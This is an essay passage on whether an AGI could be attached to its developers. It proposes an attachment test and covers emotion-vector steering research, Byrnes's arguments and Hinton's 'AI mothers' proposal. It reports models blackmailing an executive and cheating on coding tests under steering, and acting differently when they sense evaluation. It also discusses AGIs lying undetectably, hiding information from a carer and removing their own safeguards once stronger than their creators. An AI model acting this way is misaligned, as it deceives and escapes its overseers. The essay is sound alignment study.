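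Ainsworth also held that a bond belongs to an individual, not to a pair, so a developer's devotion to an AGI is not evidence that the AGI is attached to the developer.

### Four questions, turned round

Khan and Blagrove wrote their procedure for people's ties to robots and explicitly left out whether a machine could be attached to anyone. Their four questions are still a good starting point if we ask them about a machine's ties to people instead.

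| Question | Evidence for a person's tie to a robot | Evidence for an AGI's tie to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a tie at all? | Contact that outlasts the novelty, distress at a real interruption, and the person's report that the robot matters | The same, though the AGI's own report counts for little |
| Is it selective? | The person prefers this robot to a matched one that differs only in their shared history | The AGI prefers its own carer to an equally able stranger |
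| What does the robot regulate? | A bodily change, such as a smaller stress response, that depends on this robot | An internal change that depends on this person |
| Does it provide security? | Under stress the person seeks out this robot, and explores more when it is available | Under stress the AGI seeks out this person, and explores more when the person is available |

An attachment requires a yes to the first, second and fourth questions. Khan and Blagrove also insist on recording "not tested" separately from "not met". When they applied the procedure to a sample of published robot studies, none showed an attachment, and only one explicitly showed that a person preferred a particular robot.

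The question about regulation is there because "selectivity is easy to fake". A robot that remembers a user's name and history will seem to have a special relationship with that user, but it can't as easily fake a change in the user's stress response. This safeguard is weaker for testing an AGI's own attachment, because an AGI has no stress hormones and its builders could program any internal signal they liked.

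### A test with a stranger, a fault and a building

Suppose a company makes two identical copies of a brain-like AGI before either has met anyone. Maria looks after one copy for six months, while Ben, who is equally skilled and patient, looks after the other. If each copy then prefers its own carer to the other carer, who is a stranger to it, the preference can't be due to one carer being better company.

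The researchers put each copy in control of a robot in a large building it has never seen. The building contains things the AGI likes to learn about, but entering each new room drains the robot's battery and may damage a sensor. If exploring were safe and used no power, a bold AGI might explore the whole building whether or not its carer was there.

The researchers also need a way to alarm the AGI, such as occasionally scrambling its camera feed, and they must check that this alarms the AGI when it is alone. Threatening to shut it down would be a poor choice, because an AGI with almost any goal has a reason to approach whoever can stop the shutdown. For the same reason, neither Maria nor Ben can repair the camera, and the AGI has had time to learn this.

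Each copy explores the building in four conditions, which are alone, with Maria available, with Ben available, and with the two of them at opposite ends. It does each with and without the camera fault, for eight sessions in all. Before each session the researchers restore the copy to the same saved state, so it never gets used to the building. Maria and Ben stay silent, because encouragement from anyone might make the AGI try harder. In some repeats, the carer leaves halfway through.

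The researchers record whom the AGI approaches, how quickly its alarm subsides, how many new rooms it enters and how often it checks back. Khan and Blagrove point out that a partner who merely lowers someone's stress by being nearby is not a safe haven, so for Maria to be one, the AGI has to seek her out.

| What the AGI is like | When the camera fails | When it explores |
|---|---|---|
| Securely attached to Maria | Goes to Maria, settles, and sets off again | Goes furthest when Maria is available, and no further with Ben than alone |
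| Generally sociable | Goes to whoever is nearer | Goes further with either of them |
| Looking for a repair | Goes to neither, once it knows they can't help | Goes equally far in every session |
| Acting the part | Goes to Maria, settles, and sets off again | Goes furthest when Maria is available |

Several results would count against attachment. The AGI might approach Ben as readily as Maria. It might seek Maria just as often when nothing was wrong and explore no further when she was there, in which case it would only like her company. It might also switch to Ben once he had read Maria's notes and copied her manner, even though it knew who he was. Then it would be attached to a style of treatment that anyone could learn. By contrast, when Sony stopped supporting its AIBO robot dogs in 2014, some owners paid other firms to repair their own dog instead of getting a newer model.

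An AGI that stayed away from Maria when alarmed would be harder to classify, because babies with avoidant attachment do this too. If researchers could always explain such behavior as avoidant attachment, no result could refute the claim that the AGI is attached. They should therefore commit in advance to counting avoidance as attachment only if the AGI's internal alarm stays high while it looks calm, and falls when Maria comforts it unprompted. Avoidant babies' heart rates suggest that they also stay alarmed while looking calm.

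After eight hundred sessions with copies of one AGI, researchers would still have studied only one individual, so they would have to train several from scratch to learn whether their method reliably produces attachment. They should also test for attachment to the team as a whole. *Attachment security and relational networks* argues that several people together can provide a security that none of them could provide alone. An AGI raised by thirty people might not react to losing one of them but react strongly to losing all thirty.

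### Why behaviour can mislead

The AGI that is acting the part passes this test, since it could have learned what to say about Maria from human text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives an example of how training shapes such statements. The researchers asked the model how it felt about Anthropic retiring it. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it replied that it would accept the decision and had no strong fear of being shut down. After that training, it said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", but neither answer shows whether it minds being retired.

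A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their blackmail experiments on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware of being evaluated that it never blackmailed anyone in that scenario. The final version's good behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

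An attachment test has the same weakness. One-year-olds don't know what the Strange Situation is for, but an AGI that had read the psychology could probably guess why it was in an unfamiliar building with a silent carer and a failing camera. If it wanted its developers' trust, it would go to Maria whether or not it was attached to her.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying events that nobody planned as tests. Khan and Blagrove suggest using naturally occurring outages and maintenance to study people's distress at losing a robot. For an AGI, the equivalent would be Maria falling ill or moving to another project, or a real fault in its equipment. Such events are hard to compare, and they would not reveal an AGI that imitated attachment all the time.

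### What the inside of the system could add

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's activity that goes with an emotion such as fear or calm.

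The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more, raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" vector, even though nothing else in the message changed.

The researchers then steered the model by adding vectors to its activity while it worked. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the model blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of trials without steering. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and weakening it by the same amount lowered the rate to zero. In coding tasks with impossible tests, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they greatly weakened "desperate" activity and about 70 per cent of the time when they greatly strengthened it. In one of these tasks, steering made cheating more likely without leaving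 any visible sign of desperation in the transcript.

These results give researchers a way to test for attachment without relying on what an AGI says. In the building test, they could look for an internal alarm signal that rises when the camera fails, stays high while Maria is away, and falls when she arrives but not when Ben does. They could then raise the signal artificially, similar to switching on the isolation neurons in mice, and see whether the AGI went looking for Maria. If it did, its behavior would be much harder to explain as text that fits the occasion. Researchers would have to avoid training the AGI to produce the signal, because then the signal would show only that the training had worked. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to hide emotional expression could teach it to conceal what is going on inside.

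The researchers found nothing like an attachment, though they did not look for a tie to any particular person. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state. A probe for lasting states did well on the dialogues used to develop it, but on ordinary documents it picked out text with little emotional content. The vectors also work the same way for the assistant, the user and characters in fiction. The researchers do not rule out a lasting state that their methods missed, and they note that the model may not need one because it can look back at earlier text. They make no claim that the model feels anything.

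Other researchers doubt even the more modest reading. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it in text, can also detect emotions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.82 on a set of online comments, and only about 0.01 lower after the researchers removed every comment that named the emotion. So reading an emotion from a model's activity proves little. This criticism does not affect the steering results, which concern actions such as blackmail that word vectors cannot perform.

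*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions reorganise how a person thinks, for instance by narrowing attention and changing motivation, whereas Claude has only learned to represent emotional concepts. The claim about motivation is hard to reconcile with the steering results. When researchers strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model considered an activity, the activity's preference score rose by 212 points on average. On the usual scale for such scores, that would raise the chance of the model choosing an activity from 50 to about 77 per cent. Because the researchers strengthened the vector themselves, the result shows that it can change preferences but does not show how often it does so in normal use.

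### Does attachment need feeling?

If an AGI passed the building test and had the right internal signals, some people would say it was attached, and others would say it only worked as if it were.

The case for defining attachment by function is that psychologists already use the word this way. Researchers attribute bonds and attachments to voles and one-year-olds because of what they do and how their bodies respond, though nobody has confirmed what either feels. Khan and Blagrove define attachment by its function and argue that the criteria should stay the same when the kind of partner changes. They cite work by the psychologist Pehr Granqvist and colleagues, who argued criterion by criterion that believers can be attached to God. However, that work changed only the attachment figure. The believers were still human, and nobody doubted that they had feelings.

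Ainsworth's own wording favours the other side, since she wrote of pleasure at reunion, grief at loss and the experience of security. The philosopher Monique Wonderly describes attachment as a felt need in *On Being Attached* (2016). The attached person has a lasting desire to engage with something irreplaceable, feels less secure when separated from it for long, and tends to feel more secure when engaging with it. She takes security to be confidence that one is all right and can cope, and *On the Affect of Security* (2019) analyses it as a feeling of confidence in one's ability to act effectively.

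Wonderly distinguishes needing something from feeling the need for it. An AGI needs electricity whether or not it feels that need, so an AGI that valued its developers only as a power supply would not be attached to them. An AGI that became unsure of itself without Maria, and attempted less, would come much closer to attachment. The two sides disagree about whether the AGI must also feel that unsureness. Defenders of function can say that a drop in confidence that changes everything an agent does is all that matters. Their opponents can reply that we infer feeling in babies partly because they are built like us, and that there is another explanation for the behavior of a machine trained on human descriptions of feeling.

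A related argument is that attachment needs a body. Human emotions involve heart rate and hormones, and Khan and Blagrove note that a robot has no system of its own for a relationship with a person to regulate. This objection applies more to today's machines than to all possible ones. They mention a robot model in which simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine change how the robot behaves towards a particular user. Critics could still say that a simulated hormone is only a number, but that number would control what the robot did.

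Wonderly's account gives a reply to the argument that an AGI with backup copies, unlike an infant, has nothing to lose. On her account something has to be at stake, but it can be a person's sense of being able to cope. One of her examples is a man who feels unsettled when he misses his morning run, though his life is not in danger. An AGI could have its sense of being able to cope at stake if losing its carer really did disrupt its ability to act.

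### Which safety questions depend on the answer

Most safety questions depend on how the system works, not on whether it feels anything. Developers need to know whether an AGI in trouble will go to them, whether a stranger with a developer's notes could take that developer's place, and whether the behaviour will continue outside the test. An AGI that only imitates attachment might stop when the context no longer calls for it. Developers would have better grounds for expecting the behaviour to continue if an internal state drove it, whether or not the AGI felt anything.

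Whether the AGI feels anything matters mainly for what developers owe it. If separation hurts it, then moving Maria to another project harms it, and so does the test. Khan and Blagrove describe the same problem with human participants, for whom a separation is painful only if the tie is strong enough to be worth testing. Developers who are unsure whether separation hurts the AGI could use the mildest fault that produces a measurable alarm and end each session with Maria's return.

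Passing the test would not show that an AGI cared about anyone. Wonderly illustrates the difference between attachment and caring with Olivia, who is obsessed with her co-worker Tim. She becomes depressed when she doesn't see him, and she sabotages his application to a distant college because she needs him nearby. She is attached to him but doesn't care about him. Wonderly's runner rarely sees his sister and gets by perfectly well without her, but he cares about her and wants her life to go well.

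Developers hoping for value anchoring would want the AGI to have the brother's attitude, which the building test cannot detect. They would need an experiment in which helping Maria meant losing her. For example, the AGI might be handling her email when another company offers her a better job. An AGI that was attached to her without caring about her would have a motive to hide the offer from her.

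## Whether the bond would hold once the AGI is stronger than its creators

Infants seek their mothers because they cannot protect themselves. An AGI might likewise need its developers to run and repair it at first, but if it became much more capable than they were, it could look after itself. The experiment with Maria's email would not show how the AGI would behave then, because the company in that example can still switch it off.

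The bond might survive even if the AGI no longer needed its creators' protection. Attachment probably evolved because it provided protection, but the mechanism does not depend on that protection still being available. Harlow's monkeys kept preferring a cloth mother that had never defended them from anything, and adults still call their parents after a bad day. An AGI with a faithful copy of the mechanism might keep turning to Maria when something alarmed it, long after she could no longer help in an emergency. This would do little for Maria, though, because the AGI could seek comfort from her without caring what happened to her.

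### Adult children and ageing parents

People go through a similar reversal with their own parents. An adult child is usually stronger than a frail parent and can manage without them, but many still help. In the 1980s, the psychologist Victor Cicirelli suggested that people who are attached to a parent want the parent to go on existing, so they start to protect the parent when old age becomes a threat. In his 1983 study, adult children who felt closer to their parents and kept in closer contact also gave more help.

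Duty also leads people to help, but it seems to feel different. In a 1993 study of daughters caring for their mothers, Cicirelli found that daughters gave more help if they had stronger attachment or a stronger sense of obligation. Those with stronger attachment felt less burdened, while those with a stronger sense of obligation felt more burdened. In 2001 Brian Carpenter found that daughters who were more secure with their mothers gave them more emotional support but no more practical help, such as shopping or bathing. An attached AGI might therefore give its creators more emotional support than a dutiful one, but not much more practical help.

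How the parents behaved earlier matters too. In 2002 Merril Silverstein and colleagues reported on about 500 Americans first surveyed in 1971, when most were teenagers or young adults. Those who had spent more time doing things with their parents, or had received more money from them, gave them more support in middle age. But bad treatment does not reliably end the relationship. Jooyoung Kong and Sara Moorman studied about 1,000 Americans who had cared for a parent, and nearly a fifth said that the parent had abused them in childhood. These carers had more symptoms of depression than the other carers. The study included only carers, so it can't show how many maltreated children refused to give care.

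Nearly all these studies measured people's feelings and their help in the same survey, and someone who is already helping may describe the relationship more warmly. The studies support the modest claim that a good history makes willing care more likely.

Care also fails fairly often. In 2017 Yongjie Yon and colleagues pooled 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that about one in six people over 60 had suffered some form of abuse in the previous year. Most of it was psychological, and about 4 per cent of older people had suffered neglect. Spouses and others committed some of this abuse, so the figure overstates abuse by adult children. In a 2009 British survey of 220 relatives caring for someone with dementia, about half admitted to some abusive behaviour, mostly shouting, and three to physical abuse.

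In the 1980s Karl Pillemer and David Finkelhor compared abused and non-abused older people in Boston to test whether abuse comes mainly from carers exhausted by a helpless parent. They found that the abusers' own problems predicted abuse better than the victims' frailty did, and that many abusers depended on their victims for money or housing. Evidently, people can mistreat those they need. An AGI that wanted one thing its developers controlled might be more dangerous to them than an AGI that wanted nothing from them.

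### What else keeps adult children in line

Love and duty aren't the only reasons adult children look after their parents. In Singapore, parents over 60 can ask a tribunal to make their children support them, and in 2012 a Pennsylvania court upheld a ruling that a man owed about $93,000 for his mother's nursing home. Siblings and neighbours notice when somebody stops visiting. Parents can also use an inheritance as pressure, though a parent with one child can't easily threaten to leave the money to another. In 1985 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers found that older Americans with more wealth to leave got more visits and calls from their children, but only if they had at least two.

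Adult children are also vulnerable. They will grow old, they can fall ill, and a parent can still phone the police. A reader commenting on the essay *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* argued that people treat each other decently partly because they are roughly equal in strength, so even the powerful need others' cooperation. An AI far stronger than any of us would need superhuman restraint to treat us decently.

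None of these supports would restrain an AGI that was stronger than its creators. Nobody could enforce a court order against it, and it would have no inheritance to wait for and no old age to fear. The human evidence therefore shows that attached people often look after weaker parents in societies that expect them to, but not what they would do if nobody could ever hold them to account.

This is also a problem for proposals to give an AGI its independence in stages. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends aligning an AGI at first and then reducing the alignment as it develops, as parents give a growing child more freedom. The AGI's goals would come from negotiation between people and AI. But when parents give an eighteen-year-old independence, employers, friends and the law take over some of the restraint, and the eighteen-year-old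 is no stronger than they are. Nobody would take over that role from an AGI's creators.

### Byrnes argues with himself

If nobody can catch the AGI misbehaving, its good behaviour has to come from its own motives. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether human kindness could survive without the risk of being caught, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

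The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration, as people do, could brainwash people into admiring it, and then alter their brains so that they admired it more than any human now can. Its honesty may not last either. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, and he can imagine this because it might happen. A much more intelligent system could devise lies that nobody could possibly detect, so the thought of getting caught would no longer occur to it. On this view, approval produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can shame one another. The pessimist adds that people deteriorate without company or when they have unchecked power over others.

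The optimist replies with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for some thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is weak evidence because it rests on one man and a generous reading of his record, and Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist also suggests that if people need occasional contact with others to stay decent, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this because, as Byrnes argues, gut reactions go wrong in a changing world whether or not the builders keep training them.

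The optimist has a better reply, based on what makes Byrnes ashamed. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public when he is sure he is right, though he knows it will annoy them. If he feared other people's disapproval, he would dread the disagreement more. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he fears falling short of his own standard, even in private.

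Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but "it's not automatic". It depends on how the pride develops. He gives the example of Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have picked this up from friends he admires, a route Byrnes calls person-first. Or he may love wine first, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them, which Byrnes calls desire-first.

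For an AGI, the person-first route would mean choosing someone for it to admire, such as Maria, and rewarding it when she approved. Because the AGI would have been honest on only some of those occasions, it would learn to seek her approval more easily than to be honest. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is also easier to learn than honesty, because how the AGI comes across affects what Maria does next. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* argues similarly that secretly rewarding a robot whenever someone sees it following rules would teach it to want to be noticed following them. Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route for his truth-telling AGI, which would start with an innate dislike of confusion and, he hopes, grow proud of its honesty.

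A bond with the creators is a person-first design. If Byrnes is right, it is a poor foundation once the AGI no longer has to worry about what its creators find out.

His case for the optimist depends heavily on introspection by one person who describes himself as unusually neurotic, but there is some outside support. In 2019 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other front desks in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with a small sum. In the three countries where the researchers also tried a larger sum, staff contacted the owner of 72 per cent of those wallets. Security cameras made little difference, so fear of punishment doesn't explain the pattern well. Cohn and colleagues suggest that keeping more money feels more like stealing, and people don't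 like to think of themselves as thieves. The finding may not carry over to an AGI stronger than its creators, because a hotel clerk and the owner of a wallet are equals and both live among people who despise thieves.

Byrnes also considers whether other desires could gradually undermine an AGI's pride in following human norms. An AGI that wanted people to feel good might slowly shift those norms until nobody objected to its drugging everyone. The optimist thinks an AGI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes agrees with the optimist that the problem is solvable in principle, but he doesn't know how strong each motive would have to be.

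*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's scruples need not resemble human virtue as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real chance to go rogue. That is a sensible test for a system that people can mostly contain. But an AGI stronger than everyone around it would have such a chance nearly all the time, so its scruples would have to work almost without fail.

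### What power does to people

Psychologists have tried to measure whether power makes people care less about others. In a 2006 study, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone and others to remember someone having power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About a third of the powerful group drew it so that it read correctly from their own side, compared with 12 per cent of the others. This seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In 2016 the Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment with a far larger sample, mostly students at about 20 universities, and found almost no difference.

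Remembering power is a weak substitute for having it, so experiments that give people real control over money are more useful. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to divide money between themselves and their group. Those who had more followers and more choices were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who scored high on a test of honesty resisted this at first, but not as the experiment went on. These results seem to support the pessimistic view.

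Other studies suggest that power brings out traits people already have. In 2001 Serena Chen and colleagues found that power made people who tend to think about others' needs act more responsibly, and people who think in terms of fair exchange act more selfishly. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a similar difference between people who regard being moral as central to who they are and people who don't. These findings would support Byrnes's optimist. But the studies are fairly small, and the failure of the forehead experiment is a reason for caution about related findings until other laboratories have repeated them on a large scale.

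Even perfect laboratory experiments would tell us little about an AGI, because they test only small differences in power. A student who controls a few dollars for an hour still has to face the other students afterward. When the differences are this small, character and opportunity both seem to affect how people behave.

### Hinton's proposal: machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, would make the AI the parent and humans the child. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, he dismissed the idea of keeping AI submissive, because systems much smarter than us would find ways round any control. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that he instead proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". Hinton argued that any capable AI agent will want to stay alive and gain more control,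 and that the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as saying that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants".

Hinton has repeated the proposal since then without adding a method. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, he told a Toronto conference in 2026 that such AIs would also be our only protection against rogue ones, and called the idea the best he could do so far. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan describes his return to Ai4 in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Hinton said that making AI care more about us than about itself might be possible because people were still in control. He made the case again in October at the Starmus festival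 in Tenerife.

Building an AGI that acts as a mother to people would call for the caregiving system, the parent's side of the relationship. Such an AGI would not look to people for comfort, so it would not matter that they were too weak to give any. It would become concerned when they needed something, and growing stronger would make it better at helping. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward resembles this system more than anything in an infant does. He sees little use in copying love as a separate drive, because he thinks it relies on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval.

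Hinton argues that an AI stronger than its creators would not want to stop caring about them. In the version he gave in Tenerife, reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he compares the AI to a mother whose baby is crying. She may badly want to sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. For the same reason, he argues, an AI that could rewrite its own code would not remove its instinct to care.

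The argument is stronger than it may look, but it works less well for attachment. A mother offered a pill that would remove her concern for her baby would judge it by what she wants now, which is for the baby to be well, and by that standard taking it would be a disaster. An AGI that merely became distressed without Maria would judge a pill that removed its attachment by whether it relieved the distress, which the pill would do. Some people who are pining for someone would gladly take such a pill, and those who would refuse it probably also value the other person for her own sake.

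The argument is only that an AI which already cares enough about people will protect that care. It gives no reason to think an AI would care in the first place. Hinton also claimed only that most AI mothers would keep the maternal instinct, and he is relying on those to deal with any that lose it.

### Objections to the proposal

Real mothers are a less dependable model than the proposal implies. Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that many women feel no immediate connection with their babies and that much of the bond develops over time. Hinton himself mentioned that social pressure also makes mothers look after their babies, and that pressure would be missing for an AGI, as it is for adult children. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that mothers in many species, including our own, have abandoned infants when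 food or help was short. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, written by a mother of two, adds that on some nights exhaustion replaces the instinct entirely, and that some mothers present control as care.

One of her readers replied that this matters less for a machine. Mothers get tired and want other things, but an AI need not, so engineers could make care its only goal. This addresses the problem of exhaustion but makes the problem of control worse, because a mother's other interests are part of why she leaves her children alone.

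The philosopher Paul Thagard has argued that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie summarises his conclusion as that machines can at best simulate caring, which does not guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change. Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors still bond, which suggests that a particular chemistry may not be essential. The worry about changing incentives is sound whatever the system is made of.

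Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, partly agreed with Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he regards Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, in which engineers hardwire an AI to pursue only set goals within guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy, simple rules such as not running people over, and obedience to humans, which Hinton thinks will fail.

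Hinton admits that nobody knows how to build the instinct. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since tried a small version in simulation, reasoning that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. A "mother" network raises a "child" network, which thirsty people ask for water. The water is sometimes poisoned, and the child would earn more reward by continuing its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game. The mother blocks the child's harmful choices and trains it to reproduce her judgements before she leaves.

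Balogh proves that a learner whose reward and inputs ignore what happens to the other person will learn exactly the same behaviour whichever actions count as harmful, so care has to come from outside the learner's own reward. He also shows that the form of the care matters. Suppose helping is worth 3 to the learner, and a game it could play instead counts for only a fifth of its usual value while somebody is thirsty. The learner helps when the game is worth less than 15 and plays when it is worth more. A veto removes unacceptable actions from the list of choices, so it holds however much the game is worth. With the veto in place, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

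The result is neat but leaves out the hard part of Hinton's problem. In Balogh's guaranteed construction, every situation is one of 27 types fixed in advance, and he did not test a child more capable than its mother. The guarantees hold only while the veto and the network's update rule stay protected. An AGI more capable than its creators could presumably remove both, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them.

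Finally, people would be permanently dependent on the AGI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same 2025 conference, told Egan that Hinton's framing was wrong and that nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. Human parents normally try to make themselves unnecessary, but Hinton's slides in Toronto described an AI that wants people to fulfil their "full but rather limited potential". A reader of the maternal-instinct essay proposed reducing this dependence by having the AI solve only the problems people can't solve and teach them how to do it next time. That might work until nobody could understand the solutions.

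### Two designs and how people could exploit them

| | AGI as attached child | AGI as mother |
|---|---|---|
| Who protects whom | The creators protect and reassure the AGI | The AGI protects people |
| What triggers the behaviour | The AGI's own alarm, or a carer's absence | Signs that a person is in need |
| What growing stronger changes | The AGI no longer needs protection and could edit out the distress | The AGI can help more, and has a reason to keep its concern |
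| How it could harm people | It keeps its carers close against their will | It overrules people for their own good, or puts its own charges before everyone else |
| How creators could exploit it | They threaten separation or reward loyalty with contact | They fake distress or present their wishes as needs |

The attached AGI is easier for its creators to exploit early on. If Maria's employer asked for something the AGI thought was wrong and the AGI hesitated, the company could tell it that Maria would lose her job or be disappointed, or could move her to another building until it cooperated. Parents who withdraw affection from a disobedient child use the same method. The company would also have a motive to keep the AGI insecure, since an AGI that could cope without Maria would be harder to coerce.

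A caregiving AGI might see through a threat of separation more easily, but somebody who could imitate need could control it. Reed warblers raise cuckoo chicks because a single chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. People fall for similar tricks, as when a fraudster phones an elderly woman and pretends to be her grandson in jail. A mother of two describes parents who keep giving in to demanding adult children long after they should have stopped. An AGI would know far more than a warbler, but it would receive appeals from millions of people, and its creators would know better than anyone which appeals moved it.

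The creators could also decide whose needs the AGI cares about. A ewe rejects every lamb but her own, and mother rats attack intruders near the nest, so an AGI that mothered one company's staff, or one country's citizens, could be ruthless with everyone else. Hinton's proposal requires an AGI that treats all of humanity as its baby, and no animal's caregiving system extends that widely.

The makers of an AGI could also exploit it without acting in bad faith. Hinton wants AI to care about us more than it cares about itself. If an AGI built this way could suffer, its makers would have created someone who would accept any amount of suffering for them without complaint. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that anyone who builds an AI with the moral standing of a person should give it a proper sense of its own worth, which rules out a cheerful wish to be sacrificed. IBTimes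 UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that Hinton has asked whether more intelligent machines might deserve rights.

Some of these risks would shrink if the AGI took instructions from people other than those it was closest to, because nobody could then use Maria to make it obey. Another useful idea comes from Balogh's simulation, where the child judges its actions by what happens to the thirsty person rather than by what anyone reports, so a faked cry would gain nothing. A sensor in the simulation detects whether somebody has drunk clean water, but an AGI would have to find out what people really needed, partly by asking people who may lie.
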